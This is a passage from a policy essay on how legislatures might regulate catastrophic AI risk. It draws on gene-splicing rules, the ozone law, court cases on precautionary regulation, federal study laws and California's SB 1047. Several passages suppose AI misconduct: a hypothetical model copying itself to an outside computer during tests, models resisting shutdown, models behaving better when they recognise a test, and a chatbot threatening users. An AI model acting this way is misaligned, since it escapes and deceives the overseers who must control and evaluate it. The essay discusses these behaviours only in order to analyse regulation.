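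The bills also ran into a dispute about preemption. Cities such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, had started to regulate laboratories, and universities wanted one national standard that would override local rules. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard withdrew its support for the House bill when an amendment weakened the language on federal standards. A later version restored a strong override, but Kennedy's bill had none. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) also blames animosity between two House chairmen. Animosity can't be the whole explanation, because H.R. 11192 got out of committee in 1978.

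Spivak and colleagues suggest that the benefits had become obvious by then. In 1978 scientists used recombinant DNA to produce human insulin, whereas patients had previously relied on insulin from animals. These explanations are compatible, but the change in scientific opinion was probably the most important. The National Academies' *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology* observes that interest in regulation among Congress and other authorities rose and fell with the perceived risk. The NIH guidelines also gave undecided members of Congress a reason to wait, since some control already existed.

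### Relaxing the rules

Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a statute partly because NIH could revise them more easily, but the 1976 version included no procedure for revision. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on NIH's advisory committee, writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that this omission may have caused more trouble than the strictness of the rules, because any proposal to change them could look like a violation.

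NIH added a procedure at the end of 1978 and then relaxed the rules quickly. In January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for some work with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of the studies. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 research altogether. David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. Johnson reports that the advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a plan that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

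According to the National Library of Medicine, three decades of recombinant DNA research did not inadvertently produce a single new epidemic pathogen, the accident that people had feared. Walters still does not think the moratorium was a mistake, because in 1975 nobody had a firm basis for estimating the danger, and he thinks the precautions delayed research by two or three years at most. Whether that delay was reasonable depends on what people knew at the time.

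The precautions also do not deserve credit for preventing an epidemic. The best evidence is that most of the work no longer fell under the rules after 1981 and still caused no epidemic, which suggests that the ordinary experiments had been safe all along. This is much weaker evidence about work with dangerous organisms, which remained under controls. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reported that in 1981 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the early fears largely ill-founded but did not call the techniques free of risk.

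The recombinant DNA case is better evidence for temporary rules with a procedure for relaxing them than for having no statute. People who oppose a federal law on AI could cite it as an example of scientists managing a speculative risk without one. But NIH had power over most of those scientists because they depended on federal grants, which they could lose if they broke the rules. The companies that train the largest AI models mostly use private money, so Congress would probably have to pass a law to give the government the same power over them.

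### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They were popular partly because they are so stable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that this stability was also the danger. Since almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

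Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would cause more skin cancer.

The hypothesis rested on laboratory chemistry and calculation, and nobody had yet observed CFCs thinning the ozone layer. Estimates of the eventual ozone loss changed as chemists remeasured the reactions. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences estimated it at about 7%, with a range from 2% to 20%. The estimates in later reports were about 16% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984.

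Congress legislated near the start of this sequence. The ozone findings in the Clean Air Act amendments of August 1977, *Public Law 95-95* (1977), express a different degree of confidence in each step of the argument. They state that CFCs and related compounds "potentially threaten" to reduce ozone, that a reduction "will lead to" more ultraviolet radiation at the Earth's surface, and that more radiation "is likely to cause" more disease. Members who doubted the first step could therefore vote for the findings without claiming to be certain of it.

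The act then required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to study everything that might affect the stratosphere, five other agencies to research or monitor it, and the Secretary of Labor to report within six months on how many jobs might be lost if CFCs were eliminated. But even before EPA issued its final report, its Administrator had to regulate a substance promptly if he judged that it "may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere" and that this effect "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". After the final report, due within two years, the same standard of proof applied, but the rules also had to take cost and feasibility into account.

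Unusually, the act let states pass their own ozone rules until a federal regulation of the same substance took effect. After that, state rules had to be identical to the federal one, except that states could keep their rules on CFCs in spray cans. A federal agency therefore could not block the states by doing nothing. A federal AI law could do the same, preempting state rules only once a federal rule was in force.

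### What happened after the ozone law

Federal agencies banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, mainly under other statutes. EPA did not use its new power to limit CFC production until 1988, after an environmental group had sued it for failing to act and governments had agreed on a treaty. Congress had set a low standard of proof, but this did not guarantee regulation, because the law left the decision to "the Administrator's judgment". For years, successive Administrators did not make the judgment that would have obliged them to regulate.

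In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than 30%. Existing models had not predicted this because they left out reactions on ice particles in polar clouds. The Academy's estimates of long-term global loss had fallen to their lowest a year earlier, even though the danger was not passing.

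Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had finished proving that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The protocol at first required countries to cut CFC consumption by half, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. The ozone layer is now recovering, though ozone over Antarctica will probably not return to its 1980 level until the 2060s.

Of the three cases, ozone best supports the view that Congress should act before experts agree. Congress required research and gave an agency emergency powers at the same time, and the worst damage was of a kind nobody had modelled. But CFCs were easier to give up than AI is likely to be. Spray cans work with other propellants, and a fairly small number of companies made the gases and could sell substitutes.

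### What the courts require

EPA's power to regulate before anyone has proved harm depends on how judges read the statute. The leading case is about leaded petrol. In 1973 EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol gradually, under a section of the Clean Air Act that covered fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Makers of lead additives sued. A three-judge panel struck the rules down as arbitrary in January 1975, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975). The full court reheard the case and upheld the rules in March 1976.

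In *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit described agencies as "unequipped with crystal balls" but still responsible for judging the effects of unprecedented changes to the environment. The court read "endanger" to mean that EPA could assess a risk and, if the risk was significant, act to prevent the harm. It held that under a precautionary statute, regulation should come before the harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright's majority opinion also treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm could endanger the public as much as a large chance of a small one. Advocates of regulating an improbable catastrophe could draw on this reasoning.

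The Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* took the close vote as a sign of how much trouble judges have reviewing decisions about the future. Two sets of judges on the same court had read the phrase "will endanger" in opposite ways. In 1977 Congress replaced the phrase with "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" in this section and others.

The benzene case had the opposite outcome. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wanted to cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, but it had no good data on the effects on workers at or below 10 parts per million. It assumed that the limit should be as low as industry could manage because scientists had not identified a safe level of exposure to a carcinogen.

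In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against OSHA's benzene standard. The law allowed standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe workplaces. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that a workplace is unsafe only if it threatens workers with a significant risk, so OSHA had to find such a risk before it could set a standard. This part of his opinion was a plurality, meaning that no majority of the justices agreed on the reasoning. Four justices dissented, and Justice William Rehnquist voted against OSHA because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the basic policy choice to the agency.

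Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene killed one person in a thousand, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and try to reduce it. The two risks differ by a factor of a million, and he did not say where between them a risk becomes significant. He added that an agency could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, but it had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not.

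On numbers alone, existential risk from AI would pass this test, since even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is almost four times one in a thousand. But a judge would ask what the estimates were based on. OSHA lost even though everyone agreed that benzene caused cancer, because it could not show how much risk remained at 10 parts per million. A survey of people whose estimates differ by a factor of a thousand would be much weaker evidence than the studies OSHA had.

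Meeting this burden can take years. *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances* called the decision a major setback for the agency. It took OSHA until 1987 to collect the evidence and set the limit it had wanted, 1 part per million, and the old limit stayed in force until then. Without some such requirement, though, an agency could impose any cost on an industry to remove a risk that might be close to zero.

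### After *Loper Bright*

In June 2024, the Supreme Court changed how judges review such decisions when it ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under that rule, which dated from 1984, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

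*Ethyl* predates *Chevron*, but it also relied on deference. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) lists three grounds for the majority's reading: the plain meaning of the words, deference to EPA's interpretation, and Congress's decision to delete a requirement for factual findings from the provision. A court deciding the case today could use the first and third, but it could not accept EPA's reading just because it was reasonable. The case depended on the meaning of two words and closely divided the judges, so the loss of deference might have changed the result.

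*Loper Bright* has much less effect on an agency's findings of fact. If EPA concludes from conflicting studies that lead in the air harms children, a court still asks only whether the agency weighed the evidence reasonably. Congress can also explicitly give an official discretion, which the Court said judges must respect within constitutional limits. So phrases like "in the Administrator's judgment" matter more than they used to. Under a separate line of cases, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of vast economic importance. Stopping the release of a leading AI model could well be one, so a drafter who wants an agency to have that power should state it explicitly in the statute.

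### Two ways to write a trigger

The following two clauses are invented, but they are modelled on real law. The first copies the structure of the ozone trigger, which is still in force as part of the U.S. Code's *Authority of Administrator* (2013):

> If, in the Secretary's judgment, the operation of a frontier model may reasonably be anticipated to lead to a loss of control, and such loss of control may reasonably be anticipated to endanger human life, the Secretary shall promptly issue regulations to prevent it.

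The second builds in the requirement from the benzene case:

> The Secretary may regulate the operation of a frontier model only after finding, on substantial evidence, that it presents a significant risk of a loss of control that would endanger human life.

Suppose testers find that a model copied itself to an outside computer in 4 of 200 simulated trials. One research group thinks the model would do the same in ordinary use, and another thinks the simulation was too artificial to show anything. Nobody has seen it happen outside a test.

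Under the first clause, the Secretary would probably have enough evidence for the rule. She would have to explain why the trials make a real escape reasonable to anticipate and why an escape could endanger lives. The second group's objection would not defeat the rule if she had considered it and given sensible reasons for rejecting it. Under the second clause, she would have to estimate the real-world risk from a 2% rate in a simulation and show that it was significant. The disagreement between the two groups could then defeat the rule, because neither has data from ordinary use. She might have to order more tests and wait, as OSHA did.

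The first clause also uses "shall", so if she concluded that the model was dangerous and did nothing, someone could sue to make her act. Under the second, she could find a significant risk and still decline to regulate. But almost any capable model "may reasonably be anticipated" to do something unintended, so an official who disliked a company could use the first clause against it on thin evidence. Congress could limit such abuse by allowing only modest measures, such as testing or reporting, under the lower standard and requiring a finding of significant risk before a ban.

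In 1977, Congress similarly used "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health" in the same act as the general test for several air pollutants, including arsenic and cadmium. To put one of them on the list of the most hazardous pollutants, EPA had to expect more deaths or serious illness.

A trigger can also require that a danger be close. The FRONTIER Act does this by requiring an "imminent catastrophic risk", but the ozone clause does not. Courts have often had to interpret the word "imminent". Trilling (1981) counted 61 federal lawsuits under a hazardous waste law, 59 of which alleged an "imminent and substantial endangerment", and examined whether potential harm was enough to meet that standard. Judges in such cases have often accepted that a risk can be imminent even if the injury is years away. It is uncertain whether they would extend this to an AI system that has never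 hurt anyone.

### How far the analogy holds

All three hazards had mechanisms that scientists could measure. Chemists could measure how fast chlorine reacts with ozone in a laboratory and send instruments into the atmosphere to look for the products. Doctors could compare leukaemia rates among workers who had breathed different amounts of benzene. Biologists could feed *E. coli* K-12 to volunteers and see whether it survived. The power-seeking argument about AI has nothing equivalent to a reaction rate. Its steps are claims about what goals future systems will have and how people will respond, and a probability calculated by multiplying someone's guesses about those steps is still a guess.

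The Academy's central estimates of ozone loss varied by a factor of about five between 1976 and 1984, and all of them came from models of the same chemical process. In 2022, expert estimates of the probability of extinction from AI varied by a factor of a thousand, and the experts did not agree on a list of causes. An agency with a law like the 1977 ozone act could have used any of the Academy's reports to explain its decision, but one trying to regulate existential risk from AI would have to choose among experts before it could start.

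The ozone forecasts were wrong even though scientists could measure the mechanism, because the models missed the reactions that caused the Antarctic hole. In 1975 the biologists at Asilomar were in roughly the position AI researchers are in now. Fredrickson describes them inventing one scenario after another without knowing enough to choose between them. Within about three years they had enough evidence to dismiss the main scenario, because they could test weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories, where any harm would have been limited.

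Some parts of the AI problem may become measurable in the same way. Researchers can already test whether a model resists being switched off or copies itself without permission, and Congress could write requirements that take effect when tests find such behaviour. The full danger is harder to study, because nobody can safely run a small-scale trial of an AI system taking permanent control of the world. The tests could also mislead, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, a problem the biologists did not face.

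## The study and planning laws already enacted

The ozone law of 1977 ordered research and let a regulator act before that research was finished. Congress has since passed two laws on catastrophe and advanced technology that order research without giving a regulator that power or imposing duties on AI companies. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required a government assessment of risks up to and including human extinction. A section of a 2025 defence law set up a committee of senior Pentagon officials to prepare for artificial general intelligence.

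Both laws passed as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill that Congress treats as essential. Members can vote for a bill that large without having an opinion on every section, so these laws are weak evidence that most of Congress takes existential risk seriously.

### What the 2022 act ordered

In June 2022, Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*. As introduced, it would have set up a committee of federal agencies. The Federation of American Scientists, which supported the bill, conceded in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* that some global catastrophes might be unlikely but argued that their consequences were too severe to ignore.

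Congress enacted a more modest version that December. The original bill, as summarized in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), would have required the President to create the committee and carry out the assessment. The final text in the U.S. Code has no committee and gives the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), who must coordinate with officials from across the government, including NASA and the Geological Survey.

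The act defines existential risk (human extinction), global catastrophic risk (events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale"), and "global catastrophic and existential threats". The last term has a much lower threshold because it includes threats that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". A long enough failure of the national power grid might qualify.

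The act does not name AI, so the risks of AI have to come under "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". "Intentional" would cover a terrorist who uses AI to make a weapon, and "accidental" would cover a system that escapes its developers' control. Neither word fits the risk that a society gradually and willingly hands its decisions to machines.

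The assessment had to include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. It also had to estimate the risk from each of the most worrying threats "where reasonably feasible and credible", state the uncertainties in those estimates, and list possible threats, "including even those that may have very low likelihood". The Secretary had to forecast whether the risk would change significantly over ten years and explain what made it hard to assess.

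These requirements accommodate disagreement fairly well. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the median superforecaster's. A regulator might have to choose between two such figures before acting, but a report to Congress can print both and explain why they differ. (Its drafters would need new estimates, because the tournament asked about the period to 2100.)

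The act calls for narrower recommendations. The assessment must include recommendations for legislation "to support the evaluation and assessment" of these risks, so the Secretary could comply fully by asking for more studies. The Secretary may add other matters, but the act does not require advice on how to prevent a catastrophe.

### The planning requirements

The act also required a strategy for looking after the population in a catastrophe, as an annex to existing federal emergency plans. Under the U.S. Code, planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces can offer little help. The strategy must explain how people would get food, water, shelter and basic medical care, and how the government would encourage them to prepare for a period without relief.

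Such a plan does not require agreement on what would cause the disaster. The same stores of food would help after a volcanic eruption or an AI-assisted attack on the power grid. But the plan would be useless after extinction, and supplying food would not help people regain control from an AI system that had taken it. Preparedness could reduce existential risk indirectly, by stopping a severe catastrophe from becoming a permanent one.

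Only the assessment has a fixed deadline:

| Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Assessment of catastrophic and existential risk | 23 December 2023, then every ten years |
| Annex containing the strategy | None |
| National exercise to test the strategy | One year after officials add the annex |
| Report to Congress on the strategy and exercise | One year after the exercise |
| Recommendations on readiness and new powers | None |

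The exercise and the report on it both depend on the annex, so officials could postpone both indefinitely by not finishing it. The act also gives the Secretary nothing to enforce. One clause reads, "Nothing in this part shall be construed as providing new authority to the Secretary", with an exception only for coordinating the assessments and reports.

### RAND's assessment

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned the study from the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, runs for the department. According to the center's abstract of the study, *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*, the researchers summarised existing knowledge about six hazards. This differs from the gene-splicing case, where experiments settled the main question.

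*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covered AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The act lists all of these as examples except AI. Where the act lists "emerging technologies", this first assessment covered AI as a risk in its own right.

The researchers concluded that global catastrophic risk had increased in recent years and would probably keep increasing over the next decade. They expected the risk from supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets to stay roughly constant or fall, so the increase must come from the remaining four hazards, all of which people cause or can make worse. That trend alone does not show how much AI contributes or how likely AI is to cause extinction.

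RAND compared academic and policy accounts of existential risk, as well as different interpretations of human extinction. Congress had chosen its own definition, but not all researchers had been using it. For example, AI Impacts' median estimates also cover disempowerment, so a report that counts only extinction cannot use them without adjustment.

The policy scholar Roger Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, says the Department of Homeland Security published the assessment. RAND dates it to 2024, after the deadline for the report to Congress. The act does not require the President, the department or Congress to respond to the findings, and Congress has not since passed a general law on AI safety.

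The next assessment is not due until December 2033. A ten-year interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes but very long for AI. If the AI Futures Project is right that an intelligence explosion will happen in 2027, the next report will arrive six years later. Officials can reassess AI sooner, but the act does not require them to.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Department of Defense. Congress adopted the idea in section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, but called the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

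The new name is vaguer, but the text still refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), a copy of the section in a database of AI laws, gives the committee the job of writing policy for systems "more advanced than any existing advanced artificial intelligence systems". These include systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee must also:

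- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from current frontier models to brain-inspired computing;
- assess how adversaries may use AI, including whether they are pursuing AGI, and develop defences against it;
- study how advanced AI would affect military networks and the commanders who rely on them;
- write a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with measurable goals and an estimate of the money and staff it would need.

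Section 1535 never defines AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) used IBM's definition, under which AGI would match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task. Field's survey of AI researchers used a different one. Leaving the term undefined does little harm in a planning law, since officials can prepare for several versions of AGI at once. But if a law banned AGI or fined companies for building it without defining the term, companies would be unable to tell what was illegal.

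The section does not mention extinction, existential risk or loss of control either. Its closest provision requires a strategy that includes guardrails "to maintain, to the extent practical, appropriate human decision making" and assesses people's ability to override AI systems. An official who dismisses talk of extinction could still support these requirements so that a commander can stop a malfunctioning weapon.

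The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee. Its other named members are the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, and the department's chief digital and AI officer. The committee has no seat reserved for an independent scientist, though the Secretary can add representatives of defence innovation centres and other parts of the department.

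Congress gave the Secretary until 1 April 2026 to establish the committee, which must meet at least every three months. The Deputy Secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The section expires on 31 December 2027.

### Whether the committee has met

In *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the committee existed or had met. This is weak evidence that the committee had not been set up or had not met, because the section does not require the department to announce either step. As of early December 2026, the committee's report is not yet due.

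Senator Jim Banks requested a staff briefing within 60 days in a letter of 3 March 2026, which appears in his *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). He wanted the committee to examine whether AI could become good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly, and whether that would give one country a lasting lead. His other questions were about China's progress, its developers' security, sabotage and secret data centres. He did not ask whether the United States might lose control of its own systems.

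Pentagon leaders may also prefer to focus on competing with China. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 strategy memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The committee has to weigh those same risks, and its members work for Hegseth, who has already taken a position on them.

Such work can stall, as it did at another Pentagon body, the Responsible AI Working Council. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office. Officials told the auditors that other priorities had interfered. The office responsible for the council had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks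 in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April.

The auditors warned that the council could lapse again because it had no charter fixing its duties or how often it should meet. The law sets both for the steering committee, so it should be harder to neglect. But Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its senior members will delegate the work to subordinates, who might draft a report that satisfies Congress while postponing the difficult disagreements. Even with quarterly meetings, the committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due.

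### Reaching companies through contracts

Other parts of the same defence law require more than planning. Section 1533 sets up a team to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses. The assessment framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and systems still in research, which could include the most powerful ones.

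Section 1513 goes further and can affect developers. The Defense Department must write security standards for AI, covering dangers such as insider threats and tampering, and apply them to contractors through its purchasing rules. It must weigh the benefits of the standards against the drawback of "slowing down" AI development. Congress could use purchasing rules to impose other safety requirements, much as NIH used its grants to control gene splicing. A company could still avoid the rules by giving up Pentagon contracts, and security against tampering would not stop a model from escaping on its own.

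### The case for studying first

The main argument for study and planning laws is that people can support them for opposite reasons. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone may want an official warning, while a sceptic may expect the assessment to show that the fear is exaggerated. Neither has to accept the other's estimate of the risk. Preparing for a catastrophe that never happens also does far less harm than wrongly stopping a useful technology.

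Koçak and colleagues found that most disagreement over AI risk stems from disputes about causes and forecasts. A study that collects opinions or summarizes existing knowledge can describe such disputes but seldom settles them. The compulsory testing proposed in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill could at least produce new evidence. A study can also address a more practical question than how large the risk is. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 experts on which legal measures would reduce the risk.

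Congress can ignore a study or use it as an excuse for not legislating, as some members may have done with the NIH guidelines on gene splicing. Those guidelines at least controlled some research, while an assessment imposes no controls. The 2022 act also lacks a duty to regulate like the one in the ozone law.

Congress could make these laws harder to ignore without regulating companies. It could set a deadline for the emergency annex, require an AI assessment every year or two, and make a named official respond to each recommendation in writing. Section 1533 already requires briefings to Congress within 30 days of certain milestones, and Basumallik and colleagues suggest that the steering committee could have used a similar rule.

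The next defence bill is an obvious place for such changes. In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine predicted that Congress would settle the fiscal 2027 NDAA and the defence spending bill at the same time. Negotiations were still going on in mid-November. Defence bills can also do more than order studies. The 2019 bill effectively barred the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

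The steering committee's report is due in the first month of the new Congress, so the new Democratic majorities will decide whether to hold hearings on it. The committee will then have eleven months left and no further report to write. Basumallik and colleagues think its usefulness during those months will probably depend on whether Congress keeps asking about its work.

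## California's SB 1047 and SB 53: how much evidence a legislature should require

The federal study laws put no duties on AI companies. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it lacked a basis in evidence. A year later experts still disagreed about the risk, but the legislature passed a bill that asked much less of companies, SB 53, and Newsom signed it.

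### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered versions of those models made by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on additional data, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year.

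The bill's main term was "critical harm", which included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
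- other grave harms to public safety of similar severity.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. It gave no number for "mass casualties" and did not mention extinction.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety protocol. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Companies that ran large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

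The Attorney General could sue over violations and seek penalties, damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

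Many of the duties in SB 1047 required only "reasonable care", so a developer would not have been liable for everything its model did. But this standard would have left the scientific dispute to the courts. If a company thought loss of control was very unlikely and the state's expert witnesses disagreed, a court would have had to decide which precautions were reasonable.

### Whether the risks were hypothetical

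The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports.

Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose wrote to Wiener about the bill on 7 August 2024. She was the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2024), which has jurisdiction over AI. According to CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce and an opponent of the bill, she thought it "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" at the expense of demonstrable ones. She also considered the science of AI safety immature and objected that companies would have to follow federal guidance that did not exist yet. The version that passed three weeks later required developers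 only to "consider" such guidance.

On 15 August Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom urging a veto, warning of risks to the state's economy "with very little public safety benefit" (GovTech, *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*). The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the technology trade association NetChoice, called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties. It cited research concluding that language models cannot learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat.

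A speculative risk is not necessarily small. The research on learning also does not address misuse, because a model could help a terrorist build a weapon without learning anything new.

The bill's supporters were mainly worried about future systems. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) expressed deep concern about "the next generation of AI" and called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". It noted that companies would not need a licence or an agency's permission to train a model. Wiener rejected Lofgren's description of the risks because the leading developers acknowledged them too.

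Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September without fully endorsing either side. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he would not accept a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not explain this phrase, which most naturally means measuring how quickly capabilities have grown and projecting the trend forward. Researchers could do this before anyone was hurt. Such an analysis might show when a model could help make a weapon, but it would not show whether a capable model would try to escape.

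His other objections partly conflicted. He warned that a law covering only the largest models could give people a "false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous, which is an argument for a broader law. But he also complained that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic tasks, which is an argument for a narrower one. His call for adaptability overlooked the annual updates to the computing thresholds, although the $100 million minimum would have changed only with inflation.

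### The dispute over evidence

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, makes the academic case for a high standard of evidence. Bommasani also wants AI scientists to have a formal process for reaching consensus. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes and criticises Bommasani et al.'s article.

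Bommasani and his co-authors assume that scientific understanding should inform AI policy. They argue that if legislators want "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses should "meet a high evidentiary standard". This is presumably because a mistaken ban does more damage than a mistaken reporting rule and is harder to undo. To prepare for such decisions, they want researchers and policymakers to classify the risks, study the marginal risk of each, classify the possible policies, and work out which policies suit which conditions.

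Marginal risk is the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with older technology. Suppose a terrorist with a library and a search engine has a 1% chance of making a deadly pathogen, and a chatbot raises it to 1.5%. The marginal risk is then half a percentage point. (These numbers are invented.)

Casper and colleagues reply in roughly five steps:

1. The existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, and many of them have taken industry money. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.
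2. A good record can hide the danger of an unprecedented failure. The space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it in 1986.
3. If legislators insist on strong evidence before they act, they will therefore neglect some serious risks.
4. Rules that make companies test, document and report can produce the missing evidence, usually at a much lower cost than limits on what companies may build.
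5. Scientific uncertainty can therefore be a good reason to postpone such limits, but it is also a reason to adopt testing and reporting rules now.

They call limits on what developers may do "substantive" regulation, and rules about how developers work "process" regulation. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They list 15 process measures for AI, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

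Casper and colleagues also point out that in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. All of those hazards turned out to be real. However, the main fear about recombinant DNA proved unfounded, and Congress avoided an unnecessary law by waiting. The historical examples show that companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is usually wrong. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the article's seventeen authors had company ties it did not disclose, which is a reason to read the article carefully but does not refute it.

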